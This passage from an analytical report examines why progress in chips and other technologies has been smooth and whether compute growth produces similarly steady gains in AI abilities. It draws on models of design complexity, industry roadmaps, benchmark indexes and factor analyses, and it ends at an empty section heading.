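Progress may be smooth because it is the sum of many small improvements. Suppose a year's progress comes from n independent projects of equal value, each with an even chance of success. On average half of them succeed, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much progress varies from year to year, is 1/√n of that average. That is 50 percent with four projects and 1 percent with 10,000.

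The argument depends on the projects being similar in size, and in explosives they were not. According to Grace, chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT, and then in 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. Small improvements in chemistry could not have hidden that jump, however many there were. Chip-making had no comparable step, since each generation cut the smallest feature by about 30 percent, as the one before it had.

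Early progress in chips also came from only a few sources. Moore identified three, and the pace halved when, by his account, one of them (clever design) ran out. If hundreds of sources had contributed equally, losing one would hardly have changed the pace.

Improvements in chip-making also depend on one another. Flamm lists several fields that had to advance in step, including materials, optics, ultraclean manufacturing, factory automation and circuit design. At one generation every two years, a ten-year jump would require all of them to be ready for chips five generations ahead, with features about a sixth as wide (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). If each of five fields independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that far ahead, all five would be ready in one case out of 100,000.

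By contrast, one late field is enough to cause a delay. If each of the five fields independently has a one-in-ten chance of being late, at least one will be late 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^5). These probabilities are invented, but delays are more common than leaps forward in any process that needs all of its parts.

The history of computing looks more like this than like an average of independent projects, which would produce surprises in both directions. Clock rates stalled in the mid-2000s, and DRAM prices stopped falling quickly after about 2010. Both changes were fairly abrupt and for the worse. The main acceleration in chip-making came in the mid-1990s, when the time between generations fell from three years to two, but chip-makers did not leap to a much later generation.

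### Linked parts and bottlenecks

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, worked out how links between the parts of a design affect its progress. In their model a technology has n components, each with its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. Changing one component also changes the costs of d − 1 others, much as a new engine may require a new gearbox. Each attempt at innovation then runs as follows:

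1. Pick a component at random.
2. Draw new random costs for it and for the d − 1 components that depend on it.
3. Keep the new costs if their sum is lower than the old sum, and otherwise discard them all.

In the simplest case, a single component has cost c, which starts at 1, and each attempt draws a new cost uniformly between 0 and 1. The new cost is lower than c with probability c, and the average saving when it is lower is c/2, so the expected change per attempt is −c²/2. When the cost has halved, progress per attempt is a quarter of what it was, because improvements are half as likely and half as large. The average cost after t attempts is exactly 1/(1 + t).

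With linked components, the average cost after many attempts follows a power law:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The exponent contains γ, which measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component. If γd is 1, each doubling of the number of attempts halves the cost. If γd is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 percent, a common figure in studies that compare a product's cost with the number of units made so far.

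More links slow progress because several costs have to be low at once. Suppose γ is 1 and every component's cost has already fallen to a tenth of its starting value. An attempt then succeeds one time in 10 if the component affects only itself, one time in 50 if it affects one other, and about one time in 220 if it affects two others.

In this model, the number of components doesn't affect the long-run rate of improvement; having more of them only lengthens the slow start. A machine with a thousand separable parts eventually improves as fast as one with ten, while a machine with ten interdependent parts improves much more slowly. This would give a mechanism for Koh and Magee's suggestion that information technologies improve quickly because engineers can divide them into modules.

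In real designs, some components have more links than others. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it, and the easiest route is the one that disturbs the fewest parts. McNerney and colleagues show that the component that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, determines how fast the whole design improves, because its cost eventually makes up most of the total.

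The number of such bottlenecks determines whether progress is smooth. McNerney and colleagues simulated three designs of seven components, each 50,000 times. In one design, four components tied as the worst bottleneck, and the total cost fell steadily because lucky and unlucky streaks among the four averaged out. In another, a single component was much harder to improve than the rest. Its cost eventually made up most of the total, which then fell in occasional large drops separated by long flat stretches. The timing of these drops varied greatly between runs. The third design had two bottlenecks, and its results were between those of the other two.

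The average rate and the smoothness of progress depend on different properties of a design, so a technology can improve slowly but steadily, or quickly on average but erratically.

The model is much simpler than real manufacturing. Inventors in the model try changes at random and learn nothing from past attempts, and the links between components never change. McNerney and colleagues had not tested it against real technologies. They proposed comparing engineers' charts of which parts affect which with historical rates of improvement, but noted that γ is hard to measure and that the result might depend on whether a chart shows whole systems or individual parts.

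Grace raised a related question without settling it: are trends smoother when they depend on more parts? A car's top speed depends on its engine, and an engine's power depends partly on its fuel, so one might expect fuels to improve in the biggest leaps and cars in the smallest. Eight of the trends that AI Impacts studied concerned basic physics, where few parts are involved, and they weren't especially prone to jumps. Trends about products had around four times as many jumps as trends about technical measures, which is the opposite of what a simple count of parts would suggest. (The comparison is not a clean one, because many of the product trends measured things like the size of a ship, which can leap whenever somebody decides to build a very large one.)

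In McNerney and colleagues' model, adding components makes progress smoother if every component has the same number of links, because all n of them then tie as the worst bottleneck. If one component is much worse than the others, adding a hundred easy ones makes no difference in the long run.

Chip-making seems to be a hard case for the model. Flamm calls photolithography the pacing technology. If it were a single bottleneck in the model's sense, progress should have been erratic. It was not, so either photolithography is itself made up of many parts of about equal difficulty, or chip makers deliberately kept the other fields from falling behind or running ahead.

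### Technologies that improve in steps

Real technologies often improve in steps. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, followed 25 technologies in six markets, including computer storage and data transfer, with 804 years of records in total. For each technology, they took the best performance of any product on sale each year. In many years, the best performance did not change.

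Sood and colleagues built a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology stays flat for a random time and then improves by a random amount. Each technology has its own typical step and wait, which the model estimates partly from that technology's history and partly from the other technologies. When they hid the last five years of each record and tried to predict them, Step And Wait did better than traditional smooth curves, such as the S-shaped ones forecasters often use. They also found that Moore's law did not hold for all technologies, even within one market. Kryder's law, under which disk density rises 1,000-fold every 10.5 years, did not hold either. Disk density rose that fast in its fastest years, but over the whole period from 1956 to 2015 it doubled about every two years, roughly half as fast.

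A staircase can be consistent with the smooth trends in computing because it need not contain a jump in AI Impacts' sense. Suppose a technology improves only once every three years, by a factor of 2.8, which averages a doubling every two years. Each step brings three years of progress after a three-year wait, so it arrives on time. An eightfold step after the same wait would bring six years of progress and arrive three years early. To arrive ten years early, the step would have to be about 90-fold. Irregular steps of ordinary size are therefore well below the ten-year threshold.

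Sood and colleagues also counted any improvement as a step, "however small", and they looked at single technologies, whereas the usual charts of computing follow the best of several. One technology may improve while another stays flat, which makes the combined record smoother than the records of the individual technologies.

Sood and colleagues also found that technologies that had already taken many steps tended to take smaller ones with shorter waits, while technologies with long waits kept taking large steps. In markets with more rival technologies, steps were smaller and waits were longer. Sood and colleagues suggest that small, frequent steps appear when an industry agrees on a goal. In magnetic storage, for example, companies pursued areal density for 30 years and raced one another to release each improvement. The study's data do not directly measure whether an agreed goal caused this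 pattern.

### One technology replacing another

Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow while engineers master the basics, speeds up as researchers and money arrive, and slows again as the technology nears its limits or companies turn to an alternative. A long smooth trend can consist of several such curves, with each new technology taking over before progress on the previous one levels off.

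Such a handover usually produces a bend in the trend. Suppose an old technology improves by 10 percent a year, and a new one starts at a tenth of its level and improves by 60 percent a year. The new one catches up after about six years:

ln(10) ÷ ln(1.6 ÷ 1.1) ≈ 6.1 years

The record for the best available technology follows the old technology until the new one overtakes it, then follows the new one. In its first year in the lead, the new technology can raise the record by at most 60 percent. That is just under five years of progress at the old pace, so the record is at most about four years ahead of the old trend. Grace makes the same point about altitude records, where the combined trend abruptly became steeper when steady progress in rockets overtook slower progress in everything else.

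A jump happens only if the new technology is already far ahead when it enters the record. This is possible if something prevents it from competing until then. For example, aeroplanes could not cross the Atlantic without stopping until 1919, when they did so about four times as fast as the quickest liners.

Magnetoresistive heads and memory chips replaced earlier technologies without a ten-year jump in progress, while the electronic computers of the 1940s probably did bring a jump. A chain of technologies can therefore progress smoothly, but replacing one technology with another does not guarantee this.

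The size of the change may depend on which company makes it. *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II* (1992) finds that in the disk drive industry, newcomers had an advantage over established companies when the innovation was a new architecture (a new arrangement of the parts), but not when it was a new component. Read heads are components, and IBM, the oldest maker of disk drives, introduced both new types. A company that already sells the old part has good reason to switch as soon as the new one is slightly better, which would keep the change small. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the same company might instead delay the switch to protect its existing factories.

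The explanation also depends on a successor technology being ready when the current one reaches its limit. DRAM didn't have one when its capacitors became too difficult to shrink cheaply. If companies start looking for a successor when they see a limit coming, good timing is partly the result of planning, and the chip industry planned more openly than most industries.

### The industry roadmap

Flamm describes how Moore's forecast came to coordinate the industry, at first informally. Equipment makers, materials suppliers and chip makers could see roughly when the next generation of chips was due. SEMATECH formalized this coordination with a roadmap in the early 1990s, hoping that faster progress would help American chip makers compete. As suppliers spread around the world, the national roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors.

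A common schedule evens out progress. Suppliers can see when they are falling behind, and research managers can see where to send more money. Suppliers also have little reason to race far ahead, because a company whose equipment could print features three generations early would have few customers until the materials, etching tools and design software caught up. In McNerney and colleagues' model, progress is steady when several bottlenecks are about equally bad, and the roadmap may have created that situation where there had been a single bottleneck.

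The timing partly supports this account. The two-year cycle began soon after the roadmap appeared and lasted for over a decade. The change was gradual enough that the industry's roadmaps first dated it to 1995 and later to 1998. But chips had already improved steadily for about 20 years before the formal roadmap, on a three-year cycle that matched the arrival of new DRAM chips. The roadmap can therefore explain the faster pace better than the steadiness, unless Moore's informal forecast had the same effect earlier.

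The end of the two-year cycle is equally hard to interpret. Intel and others reportedly withdrew from the international roadmap around 2012. Flamm regards that year's incomplete edition as the last official one, although the industry issued another set of projections in 2015. The cycle ended in 2014, and Intel took about five years to deliver its next generation. Companies may have fallen behind schedule because they had stopped coordinating, or they may have stopped because they saw that they could no longer keep up. The roadmap covered chips, so it cannot explain why disks and fibre also improved smoothly.

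### Whether companies pace their releases

A company that makes a large advance may earn more by selling it in instalments. If its engineers achieve an eightfold improvement when the trend is a doubling every two years, it could release a product six years ahead of the trend, or sell three successive doublings to the same customers. Sood and colleagues note that competing firms may delay products to lower the cost of bringing them to market.

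Intel openly paced its products. From 2007 it marketed a cycle called "tick-tock", in which it moved an existing processor design to a new manufacturing process one year and released a better design made with that process the next. Customers therefore got a new product every year, although the manufacturing process changed only every two years. Intel acknowledged the end of this cycle in its 2016 annual report.

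But to hide a ten-year jump, a chip maker would have to do far more than spread improvements over two years. It would have to hold back about five generations of manufacturing technology while its rivals caught up. Flamm's dates suggest that Intel instead sped up its adoption of new generations. Intel left the DRAM business in 1985, and by 1991 it was adopting new generations three years later than DRAM makers did. It then moved to a two-year cycle while the rest of the industry was still on three years, and caught up in 1997.

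Moore thought competition made his law self-fulfilling. Sood and colleagues cite his remark that chip companies invested heavily to reach the predicted performance before their competitors. This would push companies to keep up with the predicted trend, and maybe to get slightly ahead of it. If they could go much further, the only reasons to hold back would be the higher cost and suppliers who were not ready. Pacing improvements for profit is most plausible for a company without close rivals, and the DRAM market had several strong rivals during the decades when prices fell fastest.

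### Factories

A new generation of chips needs new equipment, and often a new building, so even a sudden discovery reaches most buyers slowly. If a new process makes chips at a quarter of the old cost but can supply only a tenth of demand in its first year, the average chip becomes 7.5 percent cheaper to make. The full gain comes as companies build or convert more factories.

A shared input explains smooth trends in average performance better than smooth trends in record performance. AI Impacts tracks the best result so far, and a single small production line can set a record. A large enough advance would therefore have shown up in records of chip density or speed even if few customers could buy it.

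Processing costs fell in steps when manufacturers moved to larger wafers, and these steps give some idea of the size of the industry's sudden gains. Even if a 300-millimetre wafer had cost no more to process than a 200-millimetre one, the cost per area would have fallen only by a factor of 2.25, or a little over two years of progress when costs halve every two years. The real gain was smaller, and companies adopted the new size at different times.

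Slow factory construction helps prevent sudden improvements in computing metrics, but it can also make prices rise suddenly. When demand rises faster than factories can expand, buyers bid up the price of a nearly fixed supply, as they did with memory in 2025 and 2026.

### Rising research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, describe long-run growth as a product:

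growth rate = effective number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" finds that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since density grew at a roughly constant rate for most of that time, research productivity must have fallen to about an eighteenth of its earlier level. If the rise took four to five decades, the number of researchers grew by 6 or 7 percent a year.

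So the steady line on the chart came from a fast-growing input that made up for falling returns. A fixed target could produce this pattern. If everyone expects a doubling every two years, companies that fall behind spend more, and companies that are on schedule have less need to. These changes in spending then offset unexpected delays, and chips improve on time. But a growing market would have paid for more researchers even without a target. Bloom and colleagues' comparison across decades cannot separate the two explanations. That would take evidence that companies raised spending when a particular generation was running late.

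McNerney and colleagues' power law shows how growing effort can produce an exponential trend. Suppose cost falls as the number of attempts raised to the power −α, and the number of attempts grows exponentially at a rate r. Then

cost ∝ (e^(rt))^(−α) = e^(−αrt)

which is a steady percentage fall each year, as in Moore's law. The exponent tells us how much work the attempts have to do. Flamm's figure for transistors is a fall in cost of 20 to 30 percent a year. If attempts grew only as fast as the number of researchers, α would have to be between about 3.5 and 5.6. Studies that count units produced commonly find a value of about 0.3.

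The mismatch most likely arises because the number of researchers is a poor measure of attempts. Chip makers produced far more transistors each year, and each production run is a chance to find and fix a fault. Researchers also had ever cheaper computers to design with. McNerney and colleagues say that the best measure of innovative effort is still seriously disputed. Cumulative production, research spending and the passage of time are all candidates.

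Rising effort explains the absence of a slowdown better than the absence of jumps. It may also make jumps less likely, if years of intensive work use up the large gains that a single team might otherwise find by chance. Grace asked whether trends jump less when more people are trying directly to improve them, but did not test this. The many jumps in product features fit the idea, since designers are usually not mainly trying to maximise those features, but the jumps could have other causes.

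Nuclear weapons are a weak counterexample because the spending on them differed from the spending on chips. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and produced one of the largest jumps on record, but it spent that money within a few years on a physical effect that scientists had only recently discovered. Chip makers had been spending more and more on the same kind of transistor for decades, and by 2014 even that was no longer enough to deliver a new generation every two years.

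## Whether compute is a shared input for AI abilities

In the AI version of the shared-driver argument, the driver is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, each a sum or product of two numbers. Developers train a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by adjusting it until it predicts text well. A model trained with more compute usually becomes better at many tasks at once, and in that sense compute is a shared input. But most of the growth in compute comes from spending, not better chips. Other inputs have grown too, so it is hard to tell how much compute explains why abilities rise together.

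### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

The compute of a training run is a product:

compute = speed of each chip × number of chips × training time

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, fitted an exponential trend to each term for leading models since 2018:

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
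| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Total compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | 3.74–4.62 | |

The shares (which add to 101 because of rounding) compare logarithms, since the terms multiply. For chip speed, the sum is

ln 1.41 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53) = 0.344 ÷ 1.294 = 27%

The three growth rates multiply to only 3.65 because Epoch AI doesn't know all three terms for every model. Among models with all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year, close to the direct measurement. Chips may also be spending a slightly larger share of their time doing useful work, but only 22 models have an estimate of this.

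On these figures, chip speed doubles about every two years, the same pace as Moore's law. Faster chips alone would increase compute less than sixfold in five years, compared with about 1,260-fold at the measured rate of compute growth.

The breakdown counts chips, not dollars, so separating better technology from spending takes one more quantity, the cost of using a chip for an hour:

spending = number of chips × training time × cost per chip-hour
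compute = spending × (chip speed ÷ cost per chip-hour)

The term in brackets is price-performance, the calculation that a dollar buys. The split between it and spending depends on how the hourly cost changes:

| If the cost per chip-hour | Price-performance grows | Spending on a run grows | Price-performance's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls 10% a year | 1.57 times | 2.33 times | 35% |
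| stays the same | 1.41 times | 2.59 times | 27% |
| rises 10% a year | 1.28 times | 2.84 times | 19% |

So higher spending accounts for roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the growth, unless hourly costs have changed much faster than this. Moore's law explains only part of the rest, since a chip can also be faster because it is larger or does simpler arithmetic. The split also depends somewhat on the starting date. From 2017 onwards, chip speed grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which would raise its share.

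Progress in transistors also relied on rising spending, but it rose much more slowly. Chip makers' research effort per doubling of transistor density took decades to grow 18-fold. Spending on a single AI training run grows 2.59 times a year, so it rises 18-fold in about three years.

### How long the growth can last

Longer training runs will probably stop helping soonest. Epoch AI's estimate in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* is that runs of more than a year are unlikely under current conditions. OpenAI's GPT-3 trained for about two weeks in 2020. A run that began at that length and grew by a factor of 1.53 each year would reach a full year after

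ln(365 ÷ 14) ÷ ln 1.53 ≈ 7.7 years

which is around the start of 2028. Epoch AI likewise expects that an end to longer runs could slow the growth of compute after 2027. Faster and more numerous chips would still give growth of 1.41 × 1.69, or about 2.4 times a year, and compute would double every nine or ten months instead of every six.

Developers could respond by adding chips faster, by building larger clusters or spreading one run across several sites. But the total computing power of Nvidia's chips, the most widely used in AI, grows only about 2.3-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than that only by taking a rising share of the total, and developers also need many of those chips to serve customers. The largest AI supercomputers have grown at a similar pace, about 2.5-fold a year since 2019, according to Epoch AI.

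Spending also grows less steadily than technology improves, because a company can triple its budget one year and freeze it the next, but it can't buy a chip generation that doesn't exist yet. Compute could therefore deviate from its trend more easily than transistor density did.

A count of operations also leaves out part of what makes hardware useful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports growth of 2.6 times in a year for compute capacity, but 4.6 times for the capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools).

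### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Researchers measure AI abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being informative once most models score near 100 percent, often within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different papers:

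expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model should score 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The fitting procedure looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same benchmark can be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

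Scores rise faster with ability on a benchmark with a steeper slope. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59 and 72 percent. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 2 × ln 4 ÷ α points of ability, where α is the slope, or about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

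According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and the developers. Epoch AI rescales each benchmark so that random guessing counts as zero, keeps each model's best result across settings, and drops models with fewer than four scores. It then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

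The formula doesn't include compute or release dates, so any link between the index and compute comes from the data. But it assumes that each model has a single level of ability, so a smooth index can't show that such an ability exists. Better evidence is how well the single number reproduces individual scores. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The predictions accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

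Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to mean the same anywhere on the index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions set these intervals, as they do for IQ, so equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability.

### How much one factor explains

A common factor is a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation in several measured ones. One way to look for it is principal component analysis. Researchers arrange scores in a grid of models and benchmarks, then find the weighted sum of benchmarks that captures the most variation among the models. If K benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, this largest component captures

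share = r + (1 − r) ÷ K

By this formula, five unrelated benchmarks would give 20 percent and twelve would give 8 percent. If every pair correlated at 0.79, twelve benchmarks would give 81 percent.

In 2025, Epoch AI ran the analysis on the index's data, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the largest component captures about half the variation. That component's weights are positive and fairly even across graduate-level science questions, programming, competition mathematics and other tasks.

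Studies with more complete grids of scores found a stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covered 156 models and ten benchmarks, and its tests supported a single factor. Zhu's *One Capability or Many* (2026) used twelve benchmarks from a leaderboard captured in July 2026. Four of them imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with tools, and the rest cover subjects such as academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions. Its 96 rows are model configurations, so the same model can appear more than once with different reasoning settings. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, coding and science.

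| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation in the largest component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | at least 8 scores each | from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical share in tests of human abilities. Much of the difference between the AI studies probably comes from their data. Epoch AI included tests of vision and computer use, which vary more, and had to estimate missing scores from similar models. Krakauer's battery is small and covers familiar academic skills.

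The link also holds between subjects. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (Epoch AI's description of its method reverses those last two figures, apparently by mistake.)

These correlations, like those between computing metrics, don't establish a shared cause, because quantities that all rise over time correlate whatever their causes. A model from 2025 would beat a model from 2020 on nearly every test even if developers had improved each skill separately. Zhu tried to allow for this by removing the part of each benchmark that release date predicts and repeating the analysis. The largest factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common, a slightly different quantity from the one in the table,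 fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent.

One factor therefore still dominates after the adjustment, though the size of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. With only one row per model, the fall was 24 points. The adjustment removes real progress as well as the calendar effect, because newer models also have better data and methods.

The tests of professional and agent tasks did not form a separate factor in Zhu's main analysis. He then predicted each of these scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those benchmarks accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81 percent. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the simple average predicted better than the three factors. Scores on agent tasks therefore mostly rise with the other scores, with perhaps a little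 independent variation.

Krakauer's comparison suggests that the common factor may have weakened. On four benchmarks, it explained 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, it explained 64 percent. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and they yield at most three components, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even in random data.

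### Why the scores move together

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies many tasks, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each.

If one ability lies behind many tasks, a larger training run improves them all, much as a smaller transistor once improved both speed and cost. If the abilities are separate, they compete for compute, because an hour of chip time that a developer uses for coding practice is no longer available for mathematics. Separate abilities could still rise together while total compute grows quickly, but each improvement would require its own compute.

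Four explanations of the common factor are plausible, and more than one can be true.

The best evidence on whether compute is a shared input is about model size, which tends to rise with compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examines 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of reasoning and language tasks and concludes that the dominant factor largely stands in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Yet the average correlation between tasks was 0.64 before controlling for size and, by Zhu's account, 0.48 after, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the average correlation. Size also predicts some tasks much better than others, accounting for 52 percent of the variation on a task about humorous names and 12 percent on a logic puzzle about liars.

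Zhu tested the effect of compute directly on the 58 configurations with published or estimated training compute. Controlling for release date reduced the largest factor's share by 16.5 percentage points. Controlling for both date and compute reduced it by 9.3, so adding compute did not lower the share further. He suggests that date and compute overlap too much to separate their effects, since later models tend to use more compute.

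**Shared algorithms.** Almost all of these models are based on the transformer, and their developers read much of the same research. A better training method can therefore improve several companies' models on several tasks within a short time. Researchers also need compute to test new methods, so this explanation isn't fully independent of the first.

Krakauer points out that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text. This text contains mathematics, code and general knowledge, so a model that learns from more of it can improve at all three even if no single skill underlies them.

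Developers optimise for the same popular benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that this can lead it to overestimate some models, and sees some evidence that developers of openly released models optimise this way more aggressively. The choice of models also matters, because Epoch AI's index mainly compares products that their makers intended to be good at everything. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any human but could do nothing else, and a system like that has too few benchmark scores to enter the index.

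Epoch AI proposes distinguishing the deep world from the contingent one by testing models on something unusual that nobody has trained them for and seeing whether the scores follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, as Ho and colleagues define it, is the fall in the training compute that a model needs to reach a given capability. They assume that

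C = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in one generation share the same methods and data. The yearly rise in b was then measured among leading models. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

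| Source of k | k | Δb per year | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7–50 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.30 | 6 times | |

The central estimate is sixfold a year, but the range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, a modest change in k changes the estimate greatly. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 value but found no good reason to exclude it. Tracking the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, gives a central estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

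Combining these figures with the growth of compute gives a rough estimate of how much of the progress compute explains. At 4.17 times a year, compute adds

0.168 × ln 4.17 ≈ 0.24

units of capability a year, on a scale where GPT-4 stands at 1.6 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Better methods add about 0.30. Compute therefore supplies about 45 percent of the total, or between 30 and 52 percent with the values of k from the separate generations. In the model of a shared driver from the previous section, that is the share s. It is close to the share of falling computer prices in 1998 that Aizcorbe and colleagues traced to chips.

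The 0.30 is a leftover, though, like the "everything else" in the calculation for computer prices. It includes any gain that didn't need more training compute, such as cleaner data, practice on particular kinds of task, or training aimed at a benchmark. The equation also assumes that k is the same for small and large runs, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

### Where progress is uneven

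A company's models can be further ahead or behind on some kinds of task than on others, so compute can't be the only thing that differs between models. In Epoch AI's 2025 analysis, a second component, after the general one, had borderline statistical significance. It has positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, and negative weights on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, so it was named "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

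Ho and colleagues found a matching pattern in the errors of the single-number method. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. This is probably because the companies chose different targets. Epoch AI considers the Claude pattern weak evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in coding did not by itself make the models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

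These differences are small compared with the general trend, but the standard tools are also poor at detecting larger ones. Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that each is scaled to match the general index's overall rate of improvement. Even if AI had improved twice as fast at coding as at mathematics for several years, the two indexes would rise at the same overall pace. They can show only that a model or company is stronger in one subject than its general score suggests, or that a single model made a sudden gain in that subject.

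Specialisation in AI models lasts but can change. In Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), nearly every generation of Claude does better at software than its general index predicts. The shortfall in mathematics may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are both within one point of their general score. This could be because skill in coding eventually carries over to mathematics or because Anthropic started to train harder on mathematics, and the scores alone can't distinguish the two.

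## Whether steady compute growth means steady AI progress

Training compute for leading AI models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. This steady growth produces steady progress only if AI abilities respond smoothly to compute and nothing else changes suddenly. Broad measures of AI ability have risen without a large jump, although the pace has changed. Scores on some individual tests, however, rose from almost zero to almost full marks in little more than a year.

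### Chess ratings and image labels

Neither of the two AI trends in AI Impacts' record has a ten-year jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The Swedish Chess Computer Association works out the ratings by having programs play thousands of games against one another on standard hardware. It uses the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players predicts the result:

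expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

A program rated 200 Elo points above its opponent should score about 76 percent of the available game points. The Elo scale has no upper limit, and the best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line over 34 years.

The largest departure came in 2008, when the best rating was four years ahead of the trend. The association had just moved some programs to a much faster computer with eight times as much memory, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Other rating lists that kept their old hardware also recorded a large gain, so the new program accounts for part of the jump. The jump was larger on the Swedish list than on the others by roughly 120 points, which is how much the average program on the Swedish list gained. The ratings jumped when the testers suddenly raised the compute, as the model of a shared driver predicts.

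Chess programs had been improving steadily for years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and they kept improving afterward. The public, however, saw the win as a sudden advance.

The other trend comes from ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. In 2010 the best entry got 28.2 percent of the images wrong, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and in 2011 the best got 25.8 percent wrong. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut that to 16.4 percent. At the old pace of 2.4 points a year, it arrived

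(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives four years if one uses the logarithm of the error rate, and six with its reciprocal. It considers both more natural than the raw rate, because going from 50 to 49 percent wrong is easier than halving a 2 percent error rate.

The contest was only two years old, so there was little trend to compare AlexNet with. AlexNet also could not have produced a moderate jump in the raw error rate, because even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about 9.8 years early (25.8 ÷ 2.4 − 1).

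### An even trend after a change of pace

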